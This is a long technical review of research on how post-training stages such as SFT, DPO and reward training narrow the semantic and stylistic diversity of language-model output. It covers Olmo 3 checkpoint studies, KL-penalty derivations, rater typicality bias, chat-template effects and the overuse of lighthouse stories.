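Later studies disagreed about which stage was responsible. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite work that blames DPO for the loss in storytelling, reward-based training for the loss in creative tasks, and SFT for the loss in reasoning. To compare the stages directly, they tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, all descended from the same base model:

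- The Think line has three checkpoints, one each after SFT, DPO and RLVR. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million examples generated by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- The Instruct line also has three checkpoints, after the same three stages. These models answer directly, and their SFT examples come from a wider range of sources.
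- The RL-Zero line has six models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards.

The 15 tasks covered summarisation, programming, reasoning, instruction following, creative writing and questions about values. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers at temperature 0.6 and removed any written reasoning. They used the same three kinds of measure as the 2023 study, plus the Vendi score.

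The table shows changes in semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over all tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to about 1.8 by the end of either full pipeline. SFT caused most of the loss in both lines, and DPO caused a substantial further loss in Instruct only. This is compatible with the 2023 result, which concerned only the loss after SFT. RLHF may have had so much variety left to remove in that study because people wrote the Reddit summaries used for SFT, whereas other models wrote much of Olmo's SFT data.

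The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy variety. But the RL-Zero models also stayed much closer to the base model in ability. They solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. In creative writing, a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Their rewards had little to do with fiction, so it isn't surprising that their fiction stayed as varied as before.

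Alpaca, a set of general instructions, is an exception to the average. The RL-Zero model with the broadest rewards beat the base model there in 77% of comparisons, but its semantic diversity fell from 0.319 to 0.155, close to Think's 0.146. Two other RL-Zero models lost almost as much diversity without a similar gain in quality. The Vendi score fell much less, from 2.2 to 2.0. Reinforcement learning may therefore preserve variety mainly on tasks that it doesn't affect much.

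### The results for creative writing

WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts, was the only creative-writing task. The base model's output was more varied on this task than on any other, so there was more variety to lose.

| Checkpoint | Semantic diversity | Effective stories (Vendi) | Lexical diversity | Wins against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.23 | – |
| Think, after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 96.8% |
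| Think, after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 0.83 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 2.6 | 0.79 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six models | 0.52–0.55 | 6.7–7.0 | 0.29–0.40 | 49–55% |

Semantic diversity fell by 63% in both the Think and Instruct lines, and most of the fall had happened by the end of SFT (88% of it in Think and 78% in Instruct). Meanwhile, lexical diversity more than tripled. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models use varied words to express the same content.

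Part of the rise in lexical diversity may just mean that post-training stopped the model from getting stuck in loops. The base model's score of 0.23 is very low. Base models sampled at low temperatures often repeat themselves, and repetition within a story lowers the score. The study also doesn't measure sentence patterns, tone or rhetorical figures, so it doesn't show whether the prose was formulaic.

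The win rates are also limited evidence, because the opponent was a base model that had never been trained to follow requests and the judge was a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Post-training clearly produced better stories than the base model's, but the comparison doesn't show that the improvement required losing variety.

### Removed errors and real narrowing

Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the lost variety had come from mistakes, using six tasks whose answers a program could check. They measured semantic diversity among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. If post-training had reduced variety only by removing errors, the correct answers would be as varied as they were before post-training.

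The results depended heavily on the task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss in diversity remained among correct answers. The base model's diversity was 0.411 over all its programs but only 0.123 over the correct ones. The final Instruct model scored 0.093 over all programs and 0.091 over correct ones, so nearly all of the difference between the two models came from the base model's failed programs. The share of the loss that remained among correct answers, which reflects real narrowing, was 38% on a second programming benchmark, 57–64% in mathematics, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys explicit constraints such as a required format.

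Both sides of the earlier dispute were therefore partly right. IFEval is the closest of the six tasks to ordinary writing, and most of its loss of variety was real. The loss can't be split the same way for stories, because no program can mark a story as correct. People or another model would have to judge whether each one is acceptable.

Narrowing among correct answers also limits how much a model gains from sampling many answers and taking the most common one, which is one way to improve accuracy. On the school mathematics problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but it added only 0.4 percentage points to Think's 93%. Think had less room to improve, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical, so the extra ones added little information.

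### Why the comparison of training data is confounded

Karouzos and colleagues argue that where variety disappears depends on the composition of the data as well as the training method. The Think model, which learned from two models, lost 62% of its semantic diversity at SFT, while the Instruct model, which learned from more sources, lost 38%. Taken at face value, this would be good evidence for training on more varied text.

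The Olmo team started the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model, after that model's own SFT, rather than from the base model. The weights that became Instruct had therefore already lost 62% of their diversity, and the second round of SFT reduced the loss to 38%. No checkpoint received the Instruct data alone, so we don't know how much diversity a base model would lose from it. Besides having a different number of sources, the Instruct data leaves out the Think data's reasoning traces and adds examples of calling software functions.

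The same problem affects the DPO results. DPO removed more variety from Instruct, but Instruct also had more variety before DPO. The preference data differed too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the starting variety.

The recovery still shows that a narrowed model can regain some variety through further SFT. Karouzos and colleagues report a median recovery of 40% of the lost diversity, but acknowledge that this may partly reflect how a collapsed model responds to retraining. The gains were very uneven across tasks. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, semantic diversity rose from 0.090 to 0.282, compared with 0.451 for the base model. In creative writing it rose only from 0.240 to 0.276, about 12% of what SFT had removed, and on WildBench, a set of real users' requests, it fell.

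Some of the recovered variety was also of poor quality. On a second set of news articles, from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, diversity rose from 0.083 to 0.223, but the share of summaries that the judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 97% to 20%. DPO then raised that share to 95% but cut diversity to 0.075.

Since both lines end with about a third of the base model's diversity, Karouzos and colleagues suggest that broader data may delay the loss without changing its final size. They nevertheless advise developers who want variety to avoid SFT on the output of only one or two models. Both ideas are plausible, but two related training recipes from one developer are weak evidence for either. A better test would be to train several copies of the same base model on different SFT data and then apply identical preference optimisation to each.

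### Does written reasoning cause the narrowing?

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think models give similar answers because writing out their reasoning leads them to the same conclusion each time. They made the three Think checkpoints skip the reasoning and answer at once. Accuracy fell sharply on hard problems, but semantic diversity stayed low on most tasks. In creative writing, diversity rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, far below the base model's 0.540.

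They conclude that the loss of variety lies in the model's weights and that users can't reverse it by turning reasoning off. The summarisation results fit this conclusion less well. Turning reasoning off doubled the final Think model's diversity on Reddit posts from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the share of its summaries that beat the reference fell from 38% to 13%, so the added variety probably wasn't very useful either.

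### Pacing, emotion and style in fiction

Average distances between stories don't show what has changed inside them. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four checkpoints of the larger Olmo 32B model (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR). They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from *Tell Me a Story* (a collection written in guided workshops) and 100 from StoryStar (a self-publishing website). They cut each story at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, sampled five continuations from each checkpoint at each point, and compared them with the rest of the original story.

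Their main measure of pacing is how unevenly the topic moves. They measure movement as the distance between the embeddings of neighbouring sentences, and unevenness as the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean. A story that stays with one scene and then changes subject abruptly therefore scores higher than one that moves on by the same amount with every sentence, even if the steady story moves quickly.

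The table gives the results for *New Yorker* stories.

| Measure | People | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic movement | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variance in style across stories (people = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Unevenness in the distance between sentences was 8.0% below the human level in the base model, 15.1% below after SFT and 22.2% below after DPO, and it stayed there after RLVR. The average distance hardly changed and was about the same as in human writing.

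Emotion changed in a less orderly way. A classifier labelled about 20% of the human sentences as expressing conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Emotionally neutral sentences made up 29% of the human text, 13% of the base model's and 45% of the final model's. The base model's text was more dramatic than the human text, and post-training overcorrected, leaving the final model's text much less dramatic than the human text.

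The style results come from style embeddings, so they are directly relevant to stylistic narrowing. Some of the base model's huge variance is probably not useful variety. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, against 16 for people, which suggests that some were disordered. Li and colleagues sampled at a fairly high temperature of 1.2, which would make disordered text more likely.

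The base model received only the start of the story, while the other checkpoints received a chat-style request to continue it in the same voice, so some of the change from base to SFT may come from the prompt. The prompt stayed the same from SFT onwards, which makes the change at DPO easier to interpret. Variance in style across stories fell by about 40% at DPO. Among the five continuations of a single opening, variance in style was 0.83 times the base model's level after SFT, but only 0.37–0.43 times after DPO and RLVR. Preference optimisation may therefore reduce stylistic variety more than the averages for semantic diversity suggest.

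The final model also failed to adapt to the kind of fiction it was continuing, even though it had at least 40% of each story to imitate and an explicit instruction to keep the story's tone and style. Human stories from *The New Yorker* differed in style from the other two collections by up to 0.61 on the measure in the table's last row. The largest distance between collections was 0.01 for the final model's continuations.

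Because the continuations were so similar, the collection furthest from the model's usual style lost the most. The share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity fell from 41% to 20% in *New Yorker* stories, compared with drops of about seven percentage points in the workshop stories and six in StoryStar. Comparing the model with amateur fiction alone would therefore make its emotional range look nearly normal. The pattern doesn't extend to pacing, which was slightly more uneven in human StoryStar fiction than in *New Yorker* fiction.

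Li and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. Emotional intensity and unevenness of topic movement fell in all three families, but stylistic variety fell less consistently. These comparisons skip the intermediate training stages, so they can't show whether DPO plays the same role in these families. No readers took part in the study, and it is unknown whether people would notice a 22% drop in unevenness or think it made the stories worse.

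### A claim that alignment has no effect

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disagrees that post-training causes the typical AI style. He counted 24 features, including headers, bullet points and phrases such as "delve into", in text from base and instruction-tuned models, and divided each feature's rate by its rate in a sample of pretraining text. After instruction tuning, the average ratio rose by 1,194%, 174% and 138% in three pairs of models and fell by 14% in a fourth. None of these changes was statistically significant.

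The data don't support that conclusion. Failing to find a significant difference isn't evidence that two things are equal, especially when the test misses a thirteenfold increase. The averages are also unstable because a few features that barely occur in the pretraining sample produce very large ratios. All the text came from 15 requests for expository writing, and the ratios don't measure how much a model's outputs vary.

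The proposed remedy is no more convincing. Mahapatra trained small models from scratch with a bonus for spreading probability over more tokens. The recommended setting increased the number of distinct four-word phrases, but it raised perplexity on ordinary text from 48 to 787. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and at 787 the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 787 tokens. A model this uncertain will produce many unusual phrases, but few readers would want to read its text.

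The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as it appears in the pretraining sample. The phrase is so rare in that sample that the exact multiple means little, but the result suggests that some stock phrasing can appear before post-training, at least when the prompt asks for an essay.

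## Why does training for helpfulness favour a few ways of writing?

People and reward models usually judge one response, or one pair of responses, at a time. They reward a phrase each time it slightly improves an answer, without penalising it for appearing in thousands of others. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, gives a similar reason why the problem persists: the default output looks better, while the loss of variety only shows across many outputs. Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model's writing less varied by fitting it closely to narrow examples, but in reward training the loss of variety follows from the objective itself.

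### How a slight preference becomes a habit

RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. For any prompt, the distribution that does this best is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof, which rewrites the objective in terms of π*:

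E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change β log Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Z cancels out when we compare two responses, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to use either of two phrasings, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. If β is 0.1, the odds become exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model uses the higher-scoring phrasing 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, the odds become exp(4), or about 55 to 1, and it uses that phrasing 98% of the time.

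Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response that scores d higher than another wins with probability σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). A small gap of 0.2 gives a probability of 55%, so training can turn a 55:45 split among raters into an 88:12 split in the model's writing.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. They calculate that if 80% of raters prefer one of two responses and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the preferred response 99.9999% of the time. If β is 0.01, even a 51:49 preference becomes a 98:2 split in the policy's responses, and a reward model could easily pick up a difference as small as 51:49 by chance.

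The effect also compounds over a whole text. If a response contains three independent choices like the one above, the reference model makes all three in the favoured way 12.5% of the time. With β at 0.1, the trained model does so 68% of the time.

For example, Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. It often gave the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also filled some of them with non-words.

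Favouring the majority can be useful because it removes the influence of minority votes that are errors. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference data they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. But when two phrasings are equally good, favouring the majority removes one of them.

Researchers disagree about which part of the training objective causes this narrowing. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts. The second explanation fits the mathematics better, since without the penalty the best policy is to give only top-scoring responses. But Slocum and colleagues' point matters in practice, because a single number, β, controls both how closely the model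 follows the reference model and how sharply it concentrates on preferred responses. Developers who want to change only one of these need a different objective.

### Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

The KL divergence between two models depends on their order. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL, which averages over responses from the model being trained. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over responses from the reference model, so it grows very large if the model being trained stops giving responses that the reference model gives. People often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", which suggests that switching to forward KL would preserve variety.

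*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A flexible model can match a target with many peaks using either version. Whether its output is varied then depends on whether the reward, the reference model and β define a varied target.

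With a forward penalty, the best policy is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies both formulas to the two phrasings with a reward gap of 0.2.

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 : 45 | 55 : 45 |
| 0.1 | 88 : 12 | 81 : 19 |
| 0.05 | 98 : 2 | 89 : 11 |
| 0.01 | almost 100 : 0 | 98 : 2 |

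The forward penalty has a milder effect, but the less favoured phrasing still becomes rare when β is low. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting for β. With a reverse penalty that weak, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely before training. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) disputes the view that the type of penalty matters little, and argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL in RLVR. The two views are partly compatible, because the type of penalty can make a difference at moderate values of β.

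Verifiable rewards cause a different problem because they typically give every correct answer a reward of 1. The reward gap between two correct answers is then zero, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model strongly favours one correct answer, the trained model will favour it over the others just as strongly.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. They repeated the training at several values of β, and all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. Under the formula, the best policy would have kept the base model's odds between 1 and 2, so the training process itself probably added to the narrowing, for example by reinforcing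 whichever number came up more often early on.

When responses differ in both reward and familiarity, β determines which one the trained model gives more often. In another of their examples, the reference model gives one response about 6.7 times as often as a second, but the first has a reward of 0.75 and the second has a reward of 1. The familiar response remains more common if β is above about 0.13. Below that value, the rarer response becomes more common, so weakening the penalty can make an unusual response the model's default.

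These formulas describe the best solution to the objective, which real training may never reach. They imply that a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to a varied reference, but Kirk and colleagues found less variety when they raised the penalty in their summarisation experiment. In a lecture on this derivation, Lambert points out that it applies only when training includes a KL penalty, which rules out some RLVR. The final stage of Olmo 3, for example, has no KL penalty.

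### A reward for goblins

OpenAI has described how a faulty reward spread a verbal habit. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the increase to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward for good answers had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

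The habit also spread to other personalities through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

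Mentions of goblins are easy to notice and count. A reward signal could favour a sentence rhythm or a type of ending in the same way, but few people would search the logs for it. The spread of goblin mentions between personalities also suggests that training a model in several styles won't necessarily keep their habits separate.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

The goblin reward was one company's mistake, but the judgements behind reward models may have a more general bias. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. The paper calls this typicality bias and connects it with older findings in psychology, such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things simply because they encounter them often.

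Their model treats the reward as the sum of a response's true usefulness, a bonus for typicality, and noise:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The probability that a base model gives to a response serves as the measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

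If several responses are equally useful, they differ only in the first factor. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature for whole responses. For example, if the base model splits 60:40 between two equally useful openings, a γ of 3 changes the split to 77:23.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

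Five smaller base models, tested on four preference datasets, gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of these datasets, so the pattern remains when a model replaces human raters.

The evidence that raters favour typical text is fairly good, but it doesn't show that they favour it because it is typical. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, completeness and organisation, and a base model may well give clear prose a higher probability than muddled prose. Some of the estimated bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing.

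It is also unclear whether the bias is a major or minor cause of mode collapse, because its effect depends on the penalty, β, and the length of the text. The HelpSteer test used the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the total for the whole response. Using the test's estimate of 0.57 directly with a β of 0.1 would give a γ of 6.7, which is extreme sharpening. Converting the estimate for a 200-token response gives a γ of only about 1.03 with the same β, or about 3.9 with a β of 0.001.

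Collecting more judgements wouldn't solve the problem, because it would reduce random error but not the raters' consistent bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would contain this bias.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so a request for one joke gets a stock joke. A request for a distribution of jokes should get a range of them, ideally close to the range the model learned in pretraining.

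The table shows semantic diversity, averaged over the models tested, as a percentage on a scale where 100 means maximum diversity.

| Task | One response per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary requests. Asking for five responses without probabilities accounts for well over half of each gain, probably because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. In human ratings, the probabilities accounted for a larger share of the gain in two of the three tasks. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 with ordinary requests, 2.76 with five per request and 3.06 with probabilities added. For jokes, asking for five raised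 the score from 1.83 to 2.93, and adding probabilities raised it only to 3.01.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no consistent advantage over a plain request for many answers. When GPT-4o produced 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request scored 92.8% for coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. Much of this difference came from putting the verbalized sampling instruction in the system prompt, since the plain request scored 76.3% when it was placed there too. The questions tested the range of answers, not writing styles, so the result is most relevant to semantic diversity.

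*Verbalized Sampling* recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity by prompting models to produce several candidates and estimate their probabilities. A fair amount of variety therefore survives post-training and a prompt can bring it out, but users who make ordinary requests won't see it. Larger models gained more diversity from the method, while smaller ones sometimes wrote worse when they had to follow it.

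### How DPO pushes responses down

DPO has the same best policy as RLHF in theory, so it also turns slight preferences into strong ones. In practice it has another way of concentrating probability, which comes from how it treats rejected responses. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] )

This loss depends only on the difference between the two terms in the brackets. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start with a probability of 10%. If the chosen one falls to 8% and the rejected one to 1%, the loss decreases even though the model has become less likely to give the response that raters preferred.

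This happens in real training too. *MaPPO* (2025) reviews several studies in which DPO often lowered the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one, an effect *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) calls likelihood displacement. *InfoPO* (2025) traces part of this to the slope of log p, which is 1/p. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the gradient lowering it grows very large and can overwhelm the gradient raising the chosen response's probability. If the two responses share words, lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

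When training makes one response less likely, the probability it loses goes to other responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that lowering an output's probability always raises the probability of the output that was already the most likely, and calls this the squeezing effect. The table shows one training step against response D, assuming that each response has its own score and the step size is 1.

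| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69% |
| B | 25% | 20% |
| C | 14% | 10% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% |

A gained nine percentage points, mostly from B and C, because D had only one to lose. The step raises the scores of A, B and C in proportion to their current probabilities, so A's lead grows. This can happen even if no rater has compared A with B or C, or seen A at all. DPO can therefore make a model's most likely phrasing even more likely without any evidence that people like it.

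*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) stresses that lowering the probability of rejected responses is a normal and useful part of preference learning. It does harm when training keeps lowering the probability of a response that is already very unlikely. This could be common when the rejected responses come from a much weaker model, as many of Olmo 3's did, because a good model may assign them a low probability from the start.

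Squeezing could help explain why stylistic variety fell so sharply at the DPO stage in Li and colleagues' study of fiction. This is a guess, because none of these analyses of DPO measured style. Real models also share parameters across all their outputs, which makes the effects harder to predict than in the table.

### Chat templates as a trigger

Developers wrap every conversation in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Nearly all post-training examples use this template, so it could act as a cue for the assistant's usual style.

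In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without their chat templates. Diversity was higher without the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. Semantic diversity rose by 18–37% for the story prompts in WritingPrompts, and roughly doubled in three of the models for another set of short stories. Sentence counts and response lengths also varied more, so the effect wasn't limited to content.

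The exact markers mattered less than the conversational format. Yun and colleagues tried meaningless markers, then plain labels for the user and assistant, and both still produced much less variety than the bare request. Asking a model to be creative within the template raised diversity on WritingPrompts only from 0.329 to 0.343, compared with 0.477 for the bare request. Raising the temperature also had less effect with the template.

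Some of the extra variety probably comes from answers that ignore the request. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the usual template. When they then used it without the template, its score for following explicit constraints fell from 0.31 to 0.16, slightly below the base model's 0.18. A reward model also rated the answers written with the template higher.

They then fine-tuned another copy on the same data without a template. It followed constraints about as well as the standard version, and the reward model preferred its answers. Its diversity on WritingPrompts was 0.526, compared with 0.425 for the standard version. This is better evidence that the template itself reduces diversity, although it comes from one small model that had SFT but no preference optimisation.

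In another version of the experiment, Yun and colleagues added varied writing by making a third of the fine-tuning data plain, pretraining-style text without a template. Diversity on WritingPrompts rose only from 0.425 to 0.434. The model may have learned to associate the plain text with plain prompts and kept its usual style for conversations.

### Why so many lighthouses?

If models simply reproduced the frequencies in their training text, the words they overuse would be common there. Hamilton and Mimno checked this for the lighthouse stories. They used another model to extract the characters' names, settings and professions, then a statistical procedure to find a small set of the most common words. This gave the eleven words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara; the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor; and the setting, lighthouse. At least one of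 them appears in 88.3% of the stories, and adding the next 50 words raises the share to 98%.

The models share settings more than character names. Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT-5.4 Mini's and Elara in Olmo's. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely uses any of these names, but all four models often write about lighthouses.

Olmo's training data is public, so its stories allow the most direct comparison. The table gives occurrences per million words.

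| Word | Olmo's own stories | Post-training fiction | Pretraining fiction | Published novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 6,626 | 108 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Lighthouse | 1,959 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Elias | 893 | 52.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Keeper | 714 | 10.0 | 14.7 | 7.2 |
| Mara | 85 | 21.7 | 8.7 | 3.9 |

Olmo uses "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often as the word appears in its post-training fiction. Only 3.8% of the post-training stories contain any of the eleven words, but the share rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. In one set of prompts with multiple constraints, it reaches 20.4%.

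How often something appears in the training text therefore doesn't determine how often it appears in the output. Reward training can produce gaps of this size. Suppose a reference model writes a certain kind of story once in 1,000 attempts, and that kind earns 1 point more reward than the alternatives, which corresponds to raters preferring it 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, the best policy writes that kind of story 96% of the time. Adding varied stories at an earlier stage may do little if a later stage consistently favours one kind.

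Typicality bias doesn't explain the lighthouses as easily. If raters rewarded whatever was most common in the pretraining data, the stories should have ordinary names and settings. But "Elara" hardly occurs in the pretraining fiction or in novels. The bias could still favour the stories' simple plots and gentle tone, and the unusual names could come from somewhere else.

Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain Olmo without the lighthouse stories, so the higher share of these stories in the preference data suggests a cause but doesn't establish it. They also counted only the chosen response in each preference pair. DPO trains on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, so if lighthouses were equally common in both, the pairs would do little to make the model write about them more often.

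The prompts also matter. Most of the training stories came from real users' conversations, and many were fan fiction about particular characters, while few were responses to a bare request such as "Write a story". If those few were mostly lighthouse stories, the model could be matching its training data quite accurately for bare requests. The published counts combine stories from all kinds of prompts, so they can't rule this out.

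Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation, which they present as speculation. Many of the post-training stories contain copyrighted characters, crude humour or adult content, which Olmo doesn't normally produce. Alignment training may teach models to avoid such material, leaving stories about lighthouse keepers and clockmakers as the safest choice. If so, adding varied stories without such material should make lighthouse stories less common, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

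## Does the variety of the pretraining corpus carry through to the finished model?

A pretraining corpus can hold far more kinds of writing than a fine-tuning set, so it seems the natural place to add variety. Adding variety there only helps if the base model learns it and post-training preserves it.

### Registers on the web

Some registers are far more common on the web than others. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a large English web corpus that a classifier had sorted by register.

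| Register | Typical documents | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 |
| How-to instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
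| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

Lyrics and poems make up less than 1% of this text, and there is about 15 times as much machine translation. But they still come to 20 billion tokens, roughly the length of 150,000 novels, so a base model is trained on plenty of verse.

Developers then filter the text for quality, which changes the mix. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections, and examined two well-known filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages by predicting how educational a language model would rate them. DCLM-fasttext scores them by their resemblance to a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. In the experiments, each filter kept the best-scoring 29 billion tokens, or about 15%.

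The DCLM-fasttext and FineWeb-Edu filters both raised the share of knowledge articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. DCLM-fasttext kept far more creative writing and comment sections than FineWeb-Edu, which is a little surprising for a filter trained on chatbot text.

Which documents a filter keeps within each format matters more than how much of each format it keeps. A model trained on unfiltered text had a perplexity of 12.1 on held-out text, compared with 14.7 for a model trained on text filtered with FineWeb-Edu and 14.0 for one using DCLM-fasttext, so the filtered models were worse at predicting ordinary web writing. When Wettig and colleagues copied only each filter's mix of topics and formats, choosing documents at random within each category, perplexity rose only to 12.9 and 12.5. A filtered corpus can therefore contain a reasonable share of every format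 but only a narrow selection of each. Some of the lost text was surely junk, and the filters raised average benchmark accuracy from 51.6% to 54.2% and 55.1%, so developers have good reasons to use them.

Automatic methods of balancing a corpus may not restore the missing styles. Wettig and colleagues also grouped the documents by their embeddings, and the groups followed topic much more closely than format. A developer who sampled evenly from such groups would cover many subjects, but not necessarily many kinds of writing.

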